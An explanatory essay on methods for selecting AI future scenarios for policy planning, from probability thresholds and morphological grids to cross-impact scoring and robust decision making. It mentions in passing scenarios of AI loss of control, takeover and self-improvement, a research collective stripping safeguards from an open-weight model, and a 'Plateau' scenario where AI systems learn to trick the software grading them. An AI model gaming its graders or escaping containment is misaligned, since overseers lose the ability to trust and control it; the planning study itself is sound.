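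The two-year limit therefore probably excludes more AI futures than the likelihood threshold does. Suppose a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening, but not before 2031. Its probability is 500 times the LessWrong threshold, yet the British assessment would leave it out. Mengesha and colleagues say that some forecasts of extreme AI risks are already well above one in 100,000 years, and that the assessment treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks instead of a source of sudden crises.

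The two lists differ partly because they have different purposes. Officials have to prepare for the emergencies in a national risk assessment, so they need a shorter list than someone who is brainstorming. But a short horizon is a poor way to shorten the list if preparations take longer than two years.

### What a small probability is worth

A simple calculation seems to justify a threshold as low as 0.01 per cent. Suppose a future with that probability would cause a loss of $1 trillion, and studying it would lead to preparations that cut the loss by 1 per cent. The expected loss is 0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million. Cutting it by 1 per cent gives an expected benefit of $1 million, so any study that costs less appears worth doing.

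But the result depends on a guess about the probability. The study is worth $10,000 if the true probability is 0.0001 per cent and $100 million if it is 1 per cent. Planners have no record of similar events to show which figure is right, and asking an expert doesn't necessarily help. Betz describes a "guru fallacy", in which people treat an expert's estimate as a reliable probability without any reason to think the expert is good at that kind of question. The 1 per cent reduction is also a guess, and it may be optimistic for a future that nobody understands.

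The calculation also justifies too many studies. As many as 10,000 mutually exclusive futures could each have a probability of 0.01 per cent. If each would cause a $1 trillion loss and a study of each cost $500,000, every study would pass the test, and together they would cost $5 billion. People also need less evidence to justify studying a disaster if they imagine a larger loss. For a loss of $100 trillion, a study costing $1 million breaks even at a probability of one in a million.

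A planner with a limited budget has to choose among these worthwhile studies. Ranking them by expected benefit would require knowing which of the tiny probabilities are larger, and nobody knows that. The calculation is more useful for showing that a low probability alone is not a reason to ignore a future.

### Hansson's test for arguments from mere possibility

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, approaches the problem without probabilities. He holds that, under deep uncertainty, where we draw the line between possible and impossible can affect a decision as much as the choice of decision rule. People often argue from mere possibility, opposing an option only because it might lead to disaster. Hansson's symmetry tests check whether an equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion.

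In such an exchange, as Betz describes it, someone prefers option B to option A because A might have a disastrous effect, and an opponent replies that B might have an equally disastrous one. If neither side can say more than this, the possibility of disaster gives no reason to prefer B.

Suppose an adviser urges a government to ban open-weight AI models because terrorists might use one to create a pandemic virus. An opponent could reply that a ban might leave the most capable AI with a few companies, one of which might use it to seize power. If each side shows only that its scenario is possible, the government has no reason to prefer either policy. The adviser could strengthen the case for a ban by showing that an existing open-weight model gives novices substantial help with the necessary laboratory work. The opponent could respond with evidence that a ban would leave very few companies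 with capable models. Either side could get its evidence from an unpublished test or an official's practical knowledge, without needing a theory published in a journal.

Another version of the test is to check whether the same choice could also have the opposite effect. One entry in *60+ Possible Futures* is an AGI that tortures everyone who did not do their utmost to create it sooner. But an AGI could equally torture those who did help, perhaps for their recklessness. Without a reason to expect one more than the other, neither possibility should influence whether people help to build AGI.

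In the torture case, the test removes the reason for planning around the scenario. In the open-weight case, it adds a second scenario that the adviser had left out, and a balanced set would include both. The test therefore makes the use of scenarios less one-sided, but it does not reliably make the set smaller.

It can also apply to the decision to study a future at all. A detailed public study of an AI-assisted attack might help defenders, but it might also give attackers ideas. The calculated benefit of $1 million included only the help to defenders.

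A serious weakness of symmetry tests is that a determined opponent can nearly always invent a matching disaster. A warning with some evidence behind it is not symmetrical with a reply that has none, but someone has to judge the evidence. Failure to find a matching disaster may also mean only that nobody looked very hard. Betz calls these arguments weak and preliminary, and expects more detailed reasoning to replace them. The tests take little effort and catch arguments that would support the opposite conclusion just as well, but planners cannot use them to decide which of the remaining scenarios to include.

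### Requiring a mechanism but not a publication

Planners could restrict the rule further by requiring a mechanism for each future. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, objects that the permissive rule confuses possibility with ignorance. A six-year-old might believe that their offline computer game is hacked at night by a neighbour of the same age, while the computer is switched off. The child knows too little about hacking to rule this out, but that gives no one a reason to take it seriously. A planner who admits every future of this kind will have too many to consider, and perhaps none of them could happen.

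Katzav also finds Betz's strict test too demanding, because even the most thorough climate study can check a prediction against only part of what scientists know. Katzav would instead count a future as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits at least approximate knowledge of how the relevant part of the world works. Establishing this requires showing that circumstances and mechanisms similar to the real ones could bring that future about.

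Katzav's example is research on whether greenhouse gas emissions will delay the next ice age. Early estimates of the delay came from very simple models, and Katzav thinks it would have been unwise to base decisions on them. Climate scientists began to treat the delay as an established possibility once it also appeared in models that represented the climate system, still crudely, in three dimensions and over time.

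Curry suggests testing extreme scenarios by checking whether each step is possible, and then whether the outcome and its speed are compatible with physical limits. Someone planning for AI could apply this test to a scenario in which AI systems take over most of the economy within a year, asking who gives the systems access to bank accounts and factories, how quickly firms could build enough robots, and where the electricity would come from. The scenario of aliens melting computers would fail immediately because nobody can say what would cause it.

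Someone still has to decide whether a link has failed, and experts may disagree. Curry cites a survey of 90 experts on sea-level rise under severe warming. Their answers were similar overall to the IPCC's figure of about 1 metre by 2100, but when asked for a level that the rise had only a 17 per cent chance of exceeding, six gave more than 2.5 metres, and one of those gave more than 6 metres. Curry classes a future as "borderline impossible" when experts seriously disagree about whether it could happen, which keeps it available for planning.

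This kind of disagreement is an even bigger problem for AI, because researchers cannot test most mechanisms against established physics. To keep both rapid progress and stagnation in the set, a panel would have to admit scenarios whose mechanisms some of its members reject.

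## Mapping all combinations and removing contradictions

In morphological analysis, planners generate candidate futures mechanically by combining the possible states of several factors, then remove the combinations that contradict themselves. The strict and permissive rules, by contrast, apply to futures that somebody has already described. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) adopted morphological analysis partly because Norwegian security planners had used it successfully. The UK government used it for its first set of AI scenarios.

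### From factors to scenarios

Suppose a team chooses three factors. AI progress can be fast or slow, rivalry between the US and China can be high or low, and governments either have a binding safety agreement or don't. The number of combinations is the product of the number of states each factor has, here 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Adding a medium speed of progress raises this to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, and each further two-state factor doubles the total.

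The factors should be as independent of one another as possible, because otherwise many combinations will be near-duplicates or impossible. CFG first asked whether a change in each factor would alter major decisions, such as where governments invest or what safety researchers work on. It then dropped factors that it saw mainly as causes or effects of others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI systems are.

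The team then checks pairs of states for contradictions. If it decides that high rivalry and a binding agreement cannot occur together, it removes two of the eight combinations, one with fast progress and one with slow. When every factor has two states, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of 512 in a study with nine factors. Checking pairs also saves work in large studies, because twenty two-state factors form more than a million combinations but only 760 pairs of states.

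A pair test misses contradictions that appear only when three states are combined. A government might be able to afford any two of new data centres, new power stations and a tax cut, but not all three. Planners have to look for such cases separately.

Finally, the team merges combinations that would look much the same to a decision-maker and writes a narrative for each group. In the example, six combinations remain after the ban. If the team thinks an agreement makes little difference when progress is slow and rivalry is low, it can merge the combinations with and without one and write five scenarios.

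### The two-axis grid

Many planners use a simpler procedure. They pick two key uncertainties, draw them as crossing lines and write a scenario for each of the four quadrants. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* applies this procedure to the debate about AI and employment.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) has four scenarios of this kind for 2030. People Managing People's article *The Four Futures* gives the axes as the speed of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce. In the "Stalled Progress" quadrant, AI improves steadily but workers lack critical skills, so the gains go mainly to businesses and regions that already have expertise.

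Four scenarios are easy to remember, and once planners have chosen the axes they don't have to drop any combination. But the scenarios then depend almost entirely on the choice of axes, and a planner could draw 36 different grids from CFG's nine factors. Any factor without an axis also has to take a fixed value in each quadrant. If the writers put a trade war only in the quadrant with slow progress and an unprepared workforce, for example, readers will never see a trade war alongside fast progress.

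### The UK's 32 combinations

The Government Office for Science began its first set of scenarios in 2023 with five critical uncertainties, factors that are important for the outcome and hard to predict. They were the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and geopolitics. The team defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

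More than 70 experts contributed to these scenarios and a companion paper on AI risks. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team worked swiftly to have material ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and may have missed some evidence or perspectives. It scored each of the final scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each factor:

| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
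|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last row has no score above 3. Half of the 32 original combinations had cooperation at its high extreme, but none of the final scenarios represents that half. The team may have dropped those combinations because they looked implausible or because experts voted for others. They may also have seemed too benign, since the team deliberately left out largely benign scenarios.

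The team said it excluded high cooperation because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action, and these scenarios, like the 2026 set, contain no new UK policy. The office concedes that "it is implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. But leaving out British policy doesn't by itself require leaving out high cooperation, because other governments could cooperate whatever Britain did. A British official who used only this set would not test a plan against a world with high cooperation among other governments.

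### CFG's 512 combinations

CFG published four rules for excluding combinations, and they make it possible to count how many remain. The nine factors fall into four groups, with no rule linking a factor in one group to a factor in another:

| Factors | Combinations | What the rules exclude | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research; scalable alignment; escalating US–China rivalry | 8 | Without automated research: worlds with unsolved alignment or with escalating rivalry | 5 |
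| Clear front-runner; narrow US lead over China; safety agreement | 8 | A clear front-runner with a narrow US lead and no agreement | 7 |
| Powerful open-weight models; guardrails against misuse | 4 | One of the two combinations with open-weight models | 3 |
| Economically useful AI agents | 2 | Nothing | 2 |

"Scalable alignment" here means a method that reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. All four combinations of alignment and rivalry remain if automated research exists, but only one remains if it doesn't (alignment solved and no escalating rivalry), which makes five in total. Multiplying the last column gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

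The four rules therefore removed 302 combinations and left 210, which the team reduced through discussion to about ten archetypes, each covering 21 combinations on average. For one archetype, the team started from a world with automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. It asked whether open-weight models or better alignment would change what policymakers should learn from the story. If not, it merged those variations into other scenarios. CFG says that it did not target a fixed number, but also that it aimed for ten at most. Another team could reproduce the 210 combinations by applying the four rules, but it would have little reason to choose the same archetypes.

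The rules also depend on judgement. CFG presents only one of them, the front-runner rule, as removing a contradiction, and that rule wrongly excludes a Chinese front-runner. Applying it alone would have left 448 combinations. CFG based the other three rules on what it thought relevant or realistic.

The code CFG printed for its rule excluding open-weight models without large-scale misuse also does the opposite of what the rule describes. CFG codes guardrails as 1 when they are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse and 0 when they are not. The printed code excludes open-weight models = 1 with guardrails = 0, which removes the worlds with misuse that the team wanted to keep. It should have excluded guardrails = 1 instead. Both versions leave 210 worlds, because each removes one of the four combinations of these two factors. But 70 of the 210 have powerful open-weight models, and large-scale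 misuse happens in none of those under the printed code and in all of them under the corrected code. Even the corrected code would be a rough fit, since CFG defines the guardrails factor only for closed models and biological design tools.

The team seems to have followed its description rather than the code. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which contains the finished scenarios, has an ending called "Decentralised mayhem". In it, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model, and hackers then use uncensored versions for a wave of attacks.

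Taken literally, the alignment rule removes every world that has neither automated research nor scalable alignment, even though that was the state of the world when CFG did the work. CFG justifies the rule by saying that alignment matters less if AI systems never become very capable. That is a good reason to merge two combinations that differ only in whether alignment is solved, but the printed rule keeps the one in which it is solved. Here too, the finished stories differ from the code. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, progress levels off while AI systems keep learning to trick the software that grades them.

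CFG also excluded an escalating US–China rivalry without automated research, reasoning that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority until it was speeding up its own development. But governments might start a race because they expect automated research, before anyone has it. In CFG's own arms race scenario, a state-backed training run produces a leap in the automation of research. If that run had not produced the leap, the result would have been the combination CFG excluded, an escalating rivalry without automated research.

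CFG revised the set further in response to the 20 outside reviewers, none of whom had direct industry affiliations, and to current events. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, for instance, CFG rewrote one ending of its "Takeoff" scenario to include more developers in more countries. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each. The analysis covered nine factors, but CFG introduces the scenarios to readers with something close to a two-axis grid, based on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

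### From 5,760 futures to ten

Astronomers who search for alien technology often assume that a civilisation's energy use will keep growing for thousands of years. To provide a wider range of examples, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) develops scenarios for human technology 1,000 years from now.

One grid covers society and another covers technology. The society grid has two kinds of economy, four political systems and two social structures, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. The technology grid has five factors, including where in space most technology is and whether machines can act without human involvement, which gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 combinations. Together, the grids allow 16 × 360 = 5,760 futures.

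The researchers scored each pair of states within a grid from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). For society, they kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, which left three combinations. For technology, they kept only pairs that scored 3, which left 11. They noted that a smaller set of technologies would be easier to analyse, so convenience may have influenced the stricter cut-off.

This left 3 × 11 = 33 futures. The researchers then gave each society and each technology a guiding myth, such as "philosopher-king" or "living parallel to machines", and kept the 16 futures whose two myths they judged compatible. Grouping similar technologies reduced these to 10.

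Removing contradictory combinations eliminated some large possibilities. One of the four political systems was "rule by none", in which global politics has broken down or never existed, and every combination that included it was contradictory. A single ruler appears in only one of the ten scenarios, with technology much like today's. Fully autonomous technology appears in only two, both with abundant resources and widely shared power. The set therefore has no scenario in which one ruler or a small group controls fully autonomous machines, although this is a common fear in debates about AI.

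The three studies compare as follows:

| Study | Factors | All combinations | Left after consistency tests | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | 5 | 32 | 13 | 5 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | 210 | 5, with 10 endings |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues | 8 | 5,760 | 16 | 10 |

The tests removed about 59 per cent of the combinations in each of the two AI studies and more than 99 per cent in the thousand-year study. A high cut-off leaves less to judgement at the end, but it does this by ruling out pairs that the researchers considered moderately consistent, so the higher percentage doesn't make the thousand-year study more rigorous.

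### Asking experts to rate each state

A small team's opinions have a large influence on all of these results. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to widen the base with a survey. Their 14 factors include how fast AI capabilities take off, who develops advanced AI and how strong international governance is. Four of the factors have four states and ten have three, which is where the total of 15,116,544 combinations comes from (4⁴ × 3¹⁰). (The researchers put the number of states at 47, but their results list 46, which is also the number that produces this total.)

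The researchers received 79 completed surveys on how likely each state was and 42 on how large its impact would be. They scored each pair of states by averaging the two states' ratings. They say they also removed logically inconsistent pairs, though their example is a state paired with itself. An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four clusters by similarity of score, and the researchers wrote a scenario for each cluster.

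This method is weak because respondents rated each state separately, so the averages don't show whether two states are likely to occur together. Respondents gave an arms race a likelihood of 0.67, international cooperation 0.37 and strong international governance 0.43. Averaging gives 0.55 for strong governance during an arms race and 0.40 for strong governance alongside cooperation. Few experts would say that governments are more likely to build strong international institutions while racing one another than while cooperating.

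Kilian and colleagues also calculated the correlations between the ratings of different states. But a high correlation may show only that the same people gave high scores to both states. The survey is weak evidence about which combinations are coherent, though it is good evidence of what a fairly large group thought about each state in 2022.

### Scoring how states influence each other

Experts can also rate the links between states directly. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a method for this in 2006, called cross-impact balances. For each state of each factor, experts score how strongly it promotes or hinders every state of every other factor, usually from −3 to +3. The table gives invented scores for the three factors in the first example:

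| If this is the case | Effect on fast progress | Effect on high rivalry | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | −1 |
| High rivalry | +2 | – | −3 |
| Low rivalry | −1 | – | +2 |
| Agreement | −2 | −2 | – |
| No agreement | +1 | +1 | – |

The opposite state always gets the opposite score. Fast progress adds 2 to high rivalry, for instance, and takes 2 from low rivalry.

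To test a combination, an analyst takes each factor in turn and adds up the effects of the others on it. The combination is consistent if every factor is already in the state with the highest total, or ties for it. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write this as a formula. In a combination z, the total for state l of factor j is

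θ(j, l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), summed over every factor i other than j,

where zᵢ is the state that factor i has in z, and C is the score for its effect on l. The combination passes if, for every factor j, no state has a higher total than the one j is in.

One combination has fast progress, low rivalry and an agreement. Low rivalry contributes −1 to the score for fast progress and the agreement contributes −2, for a total of −3. Slow progress therefore scores +3, which is higher, so the combination fails. It fails because two moderate influences both work against fast progress. No pair in it is impossible, so an ordinary pair test would probably have kept it.

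The combination of fast progress, high rivalry and no agreement passes. Fast progress and high rivalry each total 2 + 1 = 3, while an agreement totals 1 − 3 = −2, so no agreement is the favoured state. Slow progress with low rivalry and an agreement also passes. The other six combinations fail.

Small changes in the scores can alter the result. Suppose the experts decide that slow progress makes governments much less interested in an agreement, and change that score from −1 to −3. The total for an agreement in the slow, calm world falls from +1 to −1, so that world now passes only without an agreement. The experts would need good grounds for choosing −3 over −1, but they seldom have data that would settle the choice.

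The test also favours stable scenarios, because it keeps only combinations in which no factor is under pressure to change. This can exclude crises and transitions, when factors may be under such pressure. For example, fast progress, low rivalry and an agreement might coexist for several years before the agreement slowed research, and a government might have to make its most important decisions in those years.

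### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

The best argument for morphological analysis is that it makes omissions visible. Readers can look through the grid for missing combinations, such as high cooperation in the UK set, and ask why they are missing. This is harder with a set of stories, which comes with no list of alternatives. If a team publishes its reasons for leaving combinations out, critics can dispute them one at a time without rejecting the whole study.

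A grid can also prompt planners to consider combinations they would otherwise miss. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", the UK team combined its highest score for safety with its lowest for global cooperation. A writer working from intuition might have assumed that safe AI requires cooperation.

Updating is also straightforward. One of CFG's factors was whether AI agents could reliably carry out office tasks with more than five steps. By 2026, the Government Office for Science had reported that AI systems already operated with high autonomy. A planner who now considers the question settled can fix the factor at "yes", which removes 105 of the 210 combinations.

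The choice of factors limits the range of futures before any are combined. None of these grids could produce the scenario in which central banks take advice from similar AI systems and make a financial shock worse, because none has a factor for the financial system. CFG dropped job losses as a factor because it considered them a consequence of others, while the UK's 2026 revision gave them their own factor. Kilian and colleagues' 15,116,544 combinations all vary the same 14 factors, so the size of the total can make the study look more exhaustive than it is.

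Two-state factors also leave out intermediate values. Under CFG's threefold threshold for automated research, a world in which AI agents make research 2.9 times as fast gets the same code as one in which they make no difference. CFG later restored some gradation by giving each scenario its own starting rate of growth in computing power for training, from 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" to 3.5-fold in "Takeoff". The UK team did something similar, and 12 of the 25 scores in its table are neither 1 nor 5. But both teams had already chosen their combinations using only the two extremes of each factor. Adding a middle state to each of CFG's factors would have given 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations.

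Bans on pairs build in the opinions of the people who made them. In the UK's 2026 scenarios, for example, the office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, although it accepts that law, culture or limited access could keep use low. It would be safer to keep the banned combinations on file with the reason for each ban, so that a later team could restore them if the reason stopped applying. This would take a few minutes with CFG's four rules, and lifting any one of them would restore between 30 and 70 combinations.

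A combination also leaves out the order of events. A safety agreement that governments sign before AI automates research could have very different effects from one signed afterwards, but the grid has a single entry for both. CFG dealt with this by writing its scenarios year by year, but the writers again had to choose the sequence themselves.

### Simulated experts

Cross-impact scoring takes a lot of expert time. A study with 15 factors, each with three states, needs 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross gave this work to a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in a study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The model played five experts, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed it to have the experts argue and not agree too quickly, but to finish each item with one agreed answer. The simulated panel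 chose the factors and their states, scored the links, and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

Fifteen factors with three states each allow more than 14 million combinations. Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations instead of listing the consistent combinations. Each simulation followed the energy system in five-year steps from 2025. They varied the scores at random between runs, and varied them more where the panel had been less confident. Ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, consumers and trade unions, then chose one path from four candidates. Three simulated modellers turned that path into numbers for energy models.

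According to Ross and Ross, this approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. They also published the full transcripts so that outsiders can check the reasoning behind each score. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, a more complete record than most human panels leave.

In the thousand-year study, Haqq-Misra and colleagues had given a language model a smaller role. Anthropic's Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair of states, and the researchers made the assessments themselves. The model saved them significant time, but they had to correct some of its judgements. Ross and Ross let their model work through every stage without human intervention, although their design allows people to step in. Their study is good evidence that a model can complete the procedure, but they report no comparison with human experts, so it doesn't establish that the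 model's scores are sound. Researchers could test this by giving the same factors to a human panel and a simulated one and checking whether the same combinations pass.

Making scoring less laborious eases some of the method's limits. A team can use three or four states per factor instead of two. It can replace a permanent ban with a score and a confidence rating, then rerun the analysis many times to see which combinations pass only under a narrow set of judgements. The team can also change the make-up of the panel and run everything again with little extra work.

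The gain is smaller if the simulated experts make the same mistakes. Five experts played by one model draw on the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who reached their views separately. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert. That would probably help, although models from different companies have learned from much of the same text.

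The method has other limits, whatever it costs. The simulated panel could use only a limited number of factors, and any it left out could not appear in the results. Ross and Ross also told the simulated stakeholders to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and to choose a high-emissions path only if they could justify an exception. The path the stakeholders chose therefore partly reflects that instruction.

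Ross and Ross warn that combinations of states that pass the consistency test may still be hard to justify in a narrative. Their simulations started from the panel's description of Germany in 2025, which did not meet the test, so a planner who kept only consistent combinations would have excluded the present.

Even with faster scoring, people still have to decide which differences matter enough to justify a separate scenario, and that depends on the decision the scenarios are for. CFG's 210 combinations were already far more than a minister could read, and a model that scores millions overnight makes the list longer.

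## Choosing scenarios by where plans fail

Planners can also start with the decision and choose scenarios that reveal conditions under which a plan would fail. They can group very different futures into one scenario if those futures would lead to the same choice, and split similar futures into two if the plan works in only one of them.

Researchers at RAND developed this idea into robust decision making, a method that tests plans against many futures and looks for plans that do acceptably in most of them. It grew out of a dispute over computer models of war. In 1982, while a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to use their combat models to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying that the models offered insight, not predictions. Supporters of robust decision making think the sceptics set the wrong test, because a model that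 cannot predict a war may still help a navy decide which ships to send.

### From a plan to its failures

Suppose a government plans to have a small team of inspectors test every leading AI model before its release. Analysts first agree with officials on the goal, the available actions, the main uncertainties and how the actions lead to outcomes. The goal might be that no dangerous model goes on sale untested. The uncertainties might include how fast AI capabilities grow, how many inspectors the government can hire and whether developers cooperate. A computer model, which can be quite simple, links the actions and uncertainties to the outcome.

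The analysts then run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and mark every run in which the plan misses its goal. Next, they look for a few conditions that separate the failures from the successes, a step called scenario discovery. Those conditions become the scenario, and a writer can turn them into a narrative.

Most analysts do this with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). It starts with all the runs and removes the runs in a thin slice at one end of one input's range, such as those with the slowest growth in capabilities. It picks the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats. Finally, it checks whether putting any slices back would improve the result.

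Officials can now change the plan, perhaps by training reserve inspectors, and the analysts repeat the whole process. The new plan will probably fail under different conditions, so the analysts may need new scenarios.

RAND researchers used an early version of the method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they chose 1,611 combinations of values that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000 but led to emissions that differed up to tenfold by the middle of this century. The tax alone did best where climate damage was low or new technology spread easily. Elsewhere the tax and subsidies together did better, and where the combination did worse than the tax alone, the difference was small. The researchers then had a computer search for counter-examples to this result among the inputs they had not examined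 closely, and it found none.

### Coverage and density

Analysts usually judge a description of failure by two measures. Its coverage is the share of all failures that it captures, and its density is the share of runs inside it that are failures:

coverage = failures inside the description ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the description ÷ all runs inside the description

Suppose the inspection plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The table shows what happens as the analysts add conditions, using invented numbers:

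| Conditions | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| AI capabilities double in under six months | 400 | 160 | 80% | 40% |
| The same, and the number of inspectors stays flat | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| The same, and a leading developer refuses access | 50 | 48 | 24% | 96% |

The two-condition description is a fairly good guide to when the plan fails, but it misses 80 failures. The analysts could look for a second region among the other 850 runs, which would give them another scenario.

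Coverage in this technical sense is narrower than the coverage of a scenario set. A description could capture all 200 failures and still leave out futures that the model cannot produce and those in which the plan succeeds.

A description also has to be simple enough to use. In a worked example from EMA Workbench's software guide, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The algorithm's first description contains 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100 per cent and its coverage is 51 per cent, but it needs six conditions. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four regions, each with two or three uncertainties.

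The density of 80 per cent in the table means that the plan failed in 80 per cent of the runs the analysts chose to make under those conditions. It is not the probability that the plan will fail, and a different choice of runs could give a different figure. The method can still help people who disagree about probabilities. Suppose extra inspectors would cost $50 million and prevent a loss of $500 million if capabilities grew that fast. Hiring them is worthwhile if the chance of such growth is above 10 per cent, so someone who puts it at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent can both support hiring them.

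### What counts as a failure

The scenarios the analysts find can depend on how they define failure. The next table shows scores out of 100, again invented, for three policies in three futures. A policy's regret in a future is the best score any of the three achieves there minus its own score.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, developers cooperate | Fast progress, developers resist | Lowest score | Largest regret |
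|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect after release | 90 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Inspect before release | 80 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| License every large training run | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 40 |

Officials who care most about the worst case would choose licensing, which never scores below 50, while those who want to keep their largest regret small would choose inspection before release. Both groups could reasonably call their choice robust.

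If failure means a score below 40, licensing never fails, so a study of that policy would produce no scenarios. If failure means a regret above 30, licensing fails when progress is slow, because the government has imposed costly rules it did not need. The second definition therefore adds a fairly calm future to the set.

### Capabilities for AI crises

The main application to AI so far is the capability-based planning study that Mengesha and colleagues released in August 2026. They follow the principles of robust decision making but replace the computer model with human judgement. They list 65 capabilities that a government might need in a crisis, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use.

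The scenarios come from four classes of threat, with three two-state axes in each:

| Threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many actors have the capability | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | AI acts alone or needs human approval |
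| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | Few or many actors have the capability |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Few or many actors have the capability | AI acts alone or needs human approval |

Within each class, Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. They aim for one scenario for each of the eight combinations and prefer severe ones. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but they count 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations apparently have none.

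For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions. They decide whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can rank the capabilities by any of several rules, according to the share of scenarios in which each one qualifies:

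| Rule | When a capability qualifies |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

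In a pilot, mobilising institutions and taking joint international action ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, where containing deployed AI systems ranked first, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios, and mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent. If most rules gave similar rankings in a full study, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept.

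The pilot is far too small to establish this. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so themselves instead of consulting a large panel. They call the numbers illustrative. A full study would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairings. The team would divide these among many raters, with some overlap to check agreement, but still expects the experts' time to be the main constraint.

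The pilot's results also suggest a problem with ranking capabilities separately. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government that could afford only the top three might have no adequate response, even though each purchase looked sensible by itself. It would need to compare packages of capabilities instead.

The study also differs from scenario discovery in that the team chose the scenarios before rating any capabilities. But the ratings can still reveal weak points. In the scenario "Winning the AGI Race", the team rated none of the capabilities as indispensable. The team suggests that either its list of capabilities has a gap or an emergency response cannot solve the problem.

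### When most of the scenarios are disasters

In the 2000s, US officials had already written 15 national planning scenarios and used them to list what federal, state and local bodies should be able to do. According to *Emergency Planning*, a US government summary, they aimed for a "minimum number of credible scenarios" that would establish the range of response requirements. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism, including a nuclear explosion and attacks with anthrax and plague. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

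Mengesha and colleagues take this as a warning about their own method. If planners give every scenario equal weight, the mix of scenarios determines the ranking. In the American set, a capability that helped in every terrorist attack and nothing else would qualify in 80 per cent of scenarios, compared with 20 per cent for one that helped only in natural disasters, however often hurricanes occurred. Explicit weights could correct this, but planners would then need the likelihood estimates that the method is meant to avoid.

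The bias does less damage if the same capabilities are useful in many emergencies. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in July 2005 that most preparedness capabilities apply to all emergencies, although preventing terrorist attacks requires some special ones. For instance, a hospital that can treat hundreds of blast victims is better prepared for an earthquake. The excess of terrorism scenarios was therefore more likely to distort plans for prevention than for response.

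Sarma and colleagues use a similar argument to advise planners to focus on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those for which preparation is inadequate. In their experience, planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. They want to counter the tendency to plan for futures that seem comfortable and probable. By their criteria, a scenario must both strain existing plans and have serious effects, so a moderate crisis that nobody has prepared for could be a better choice than a larger one with a tested response.

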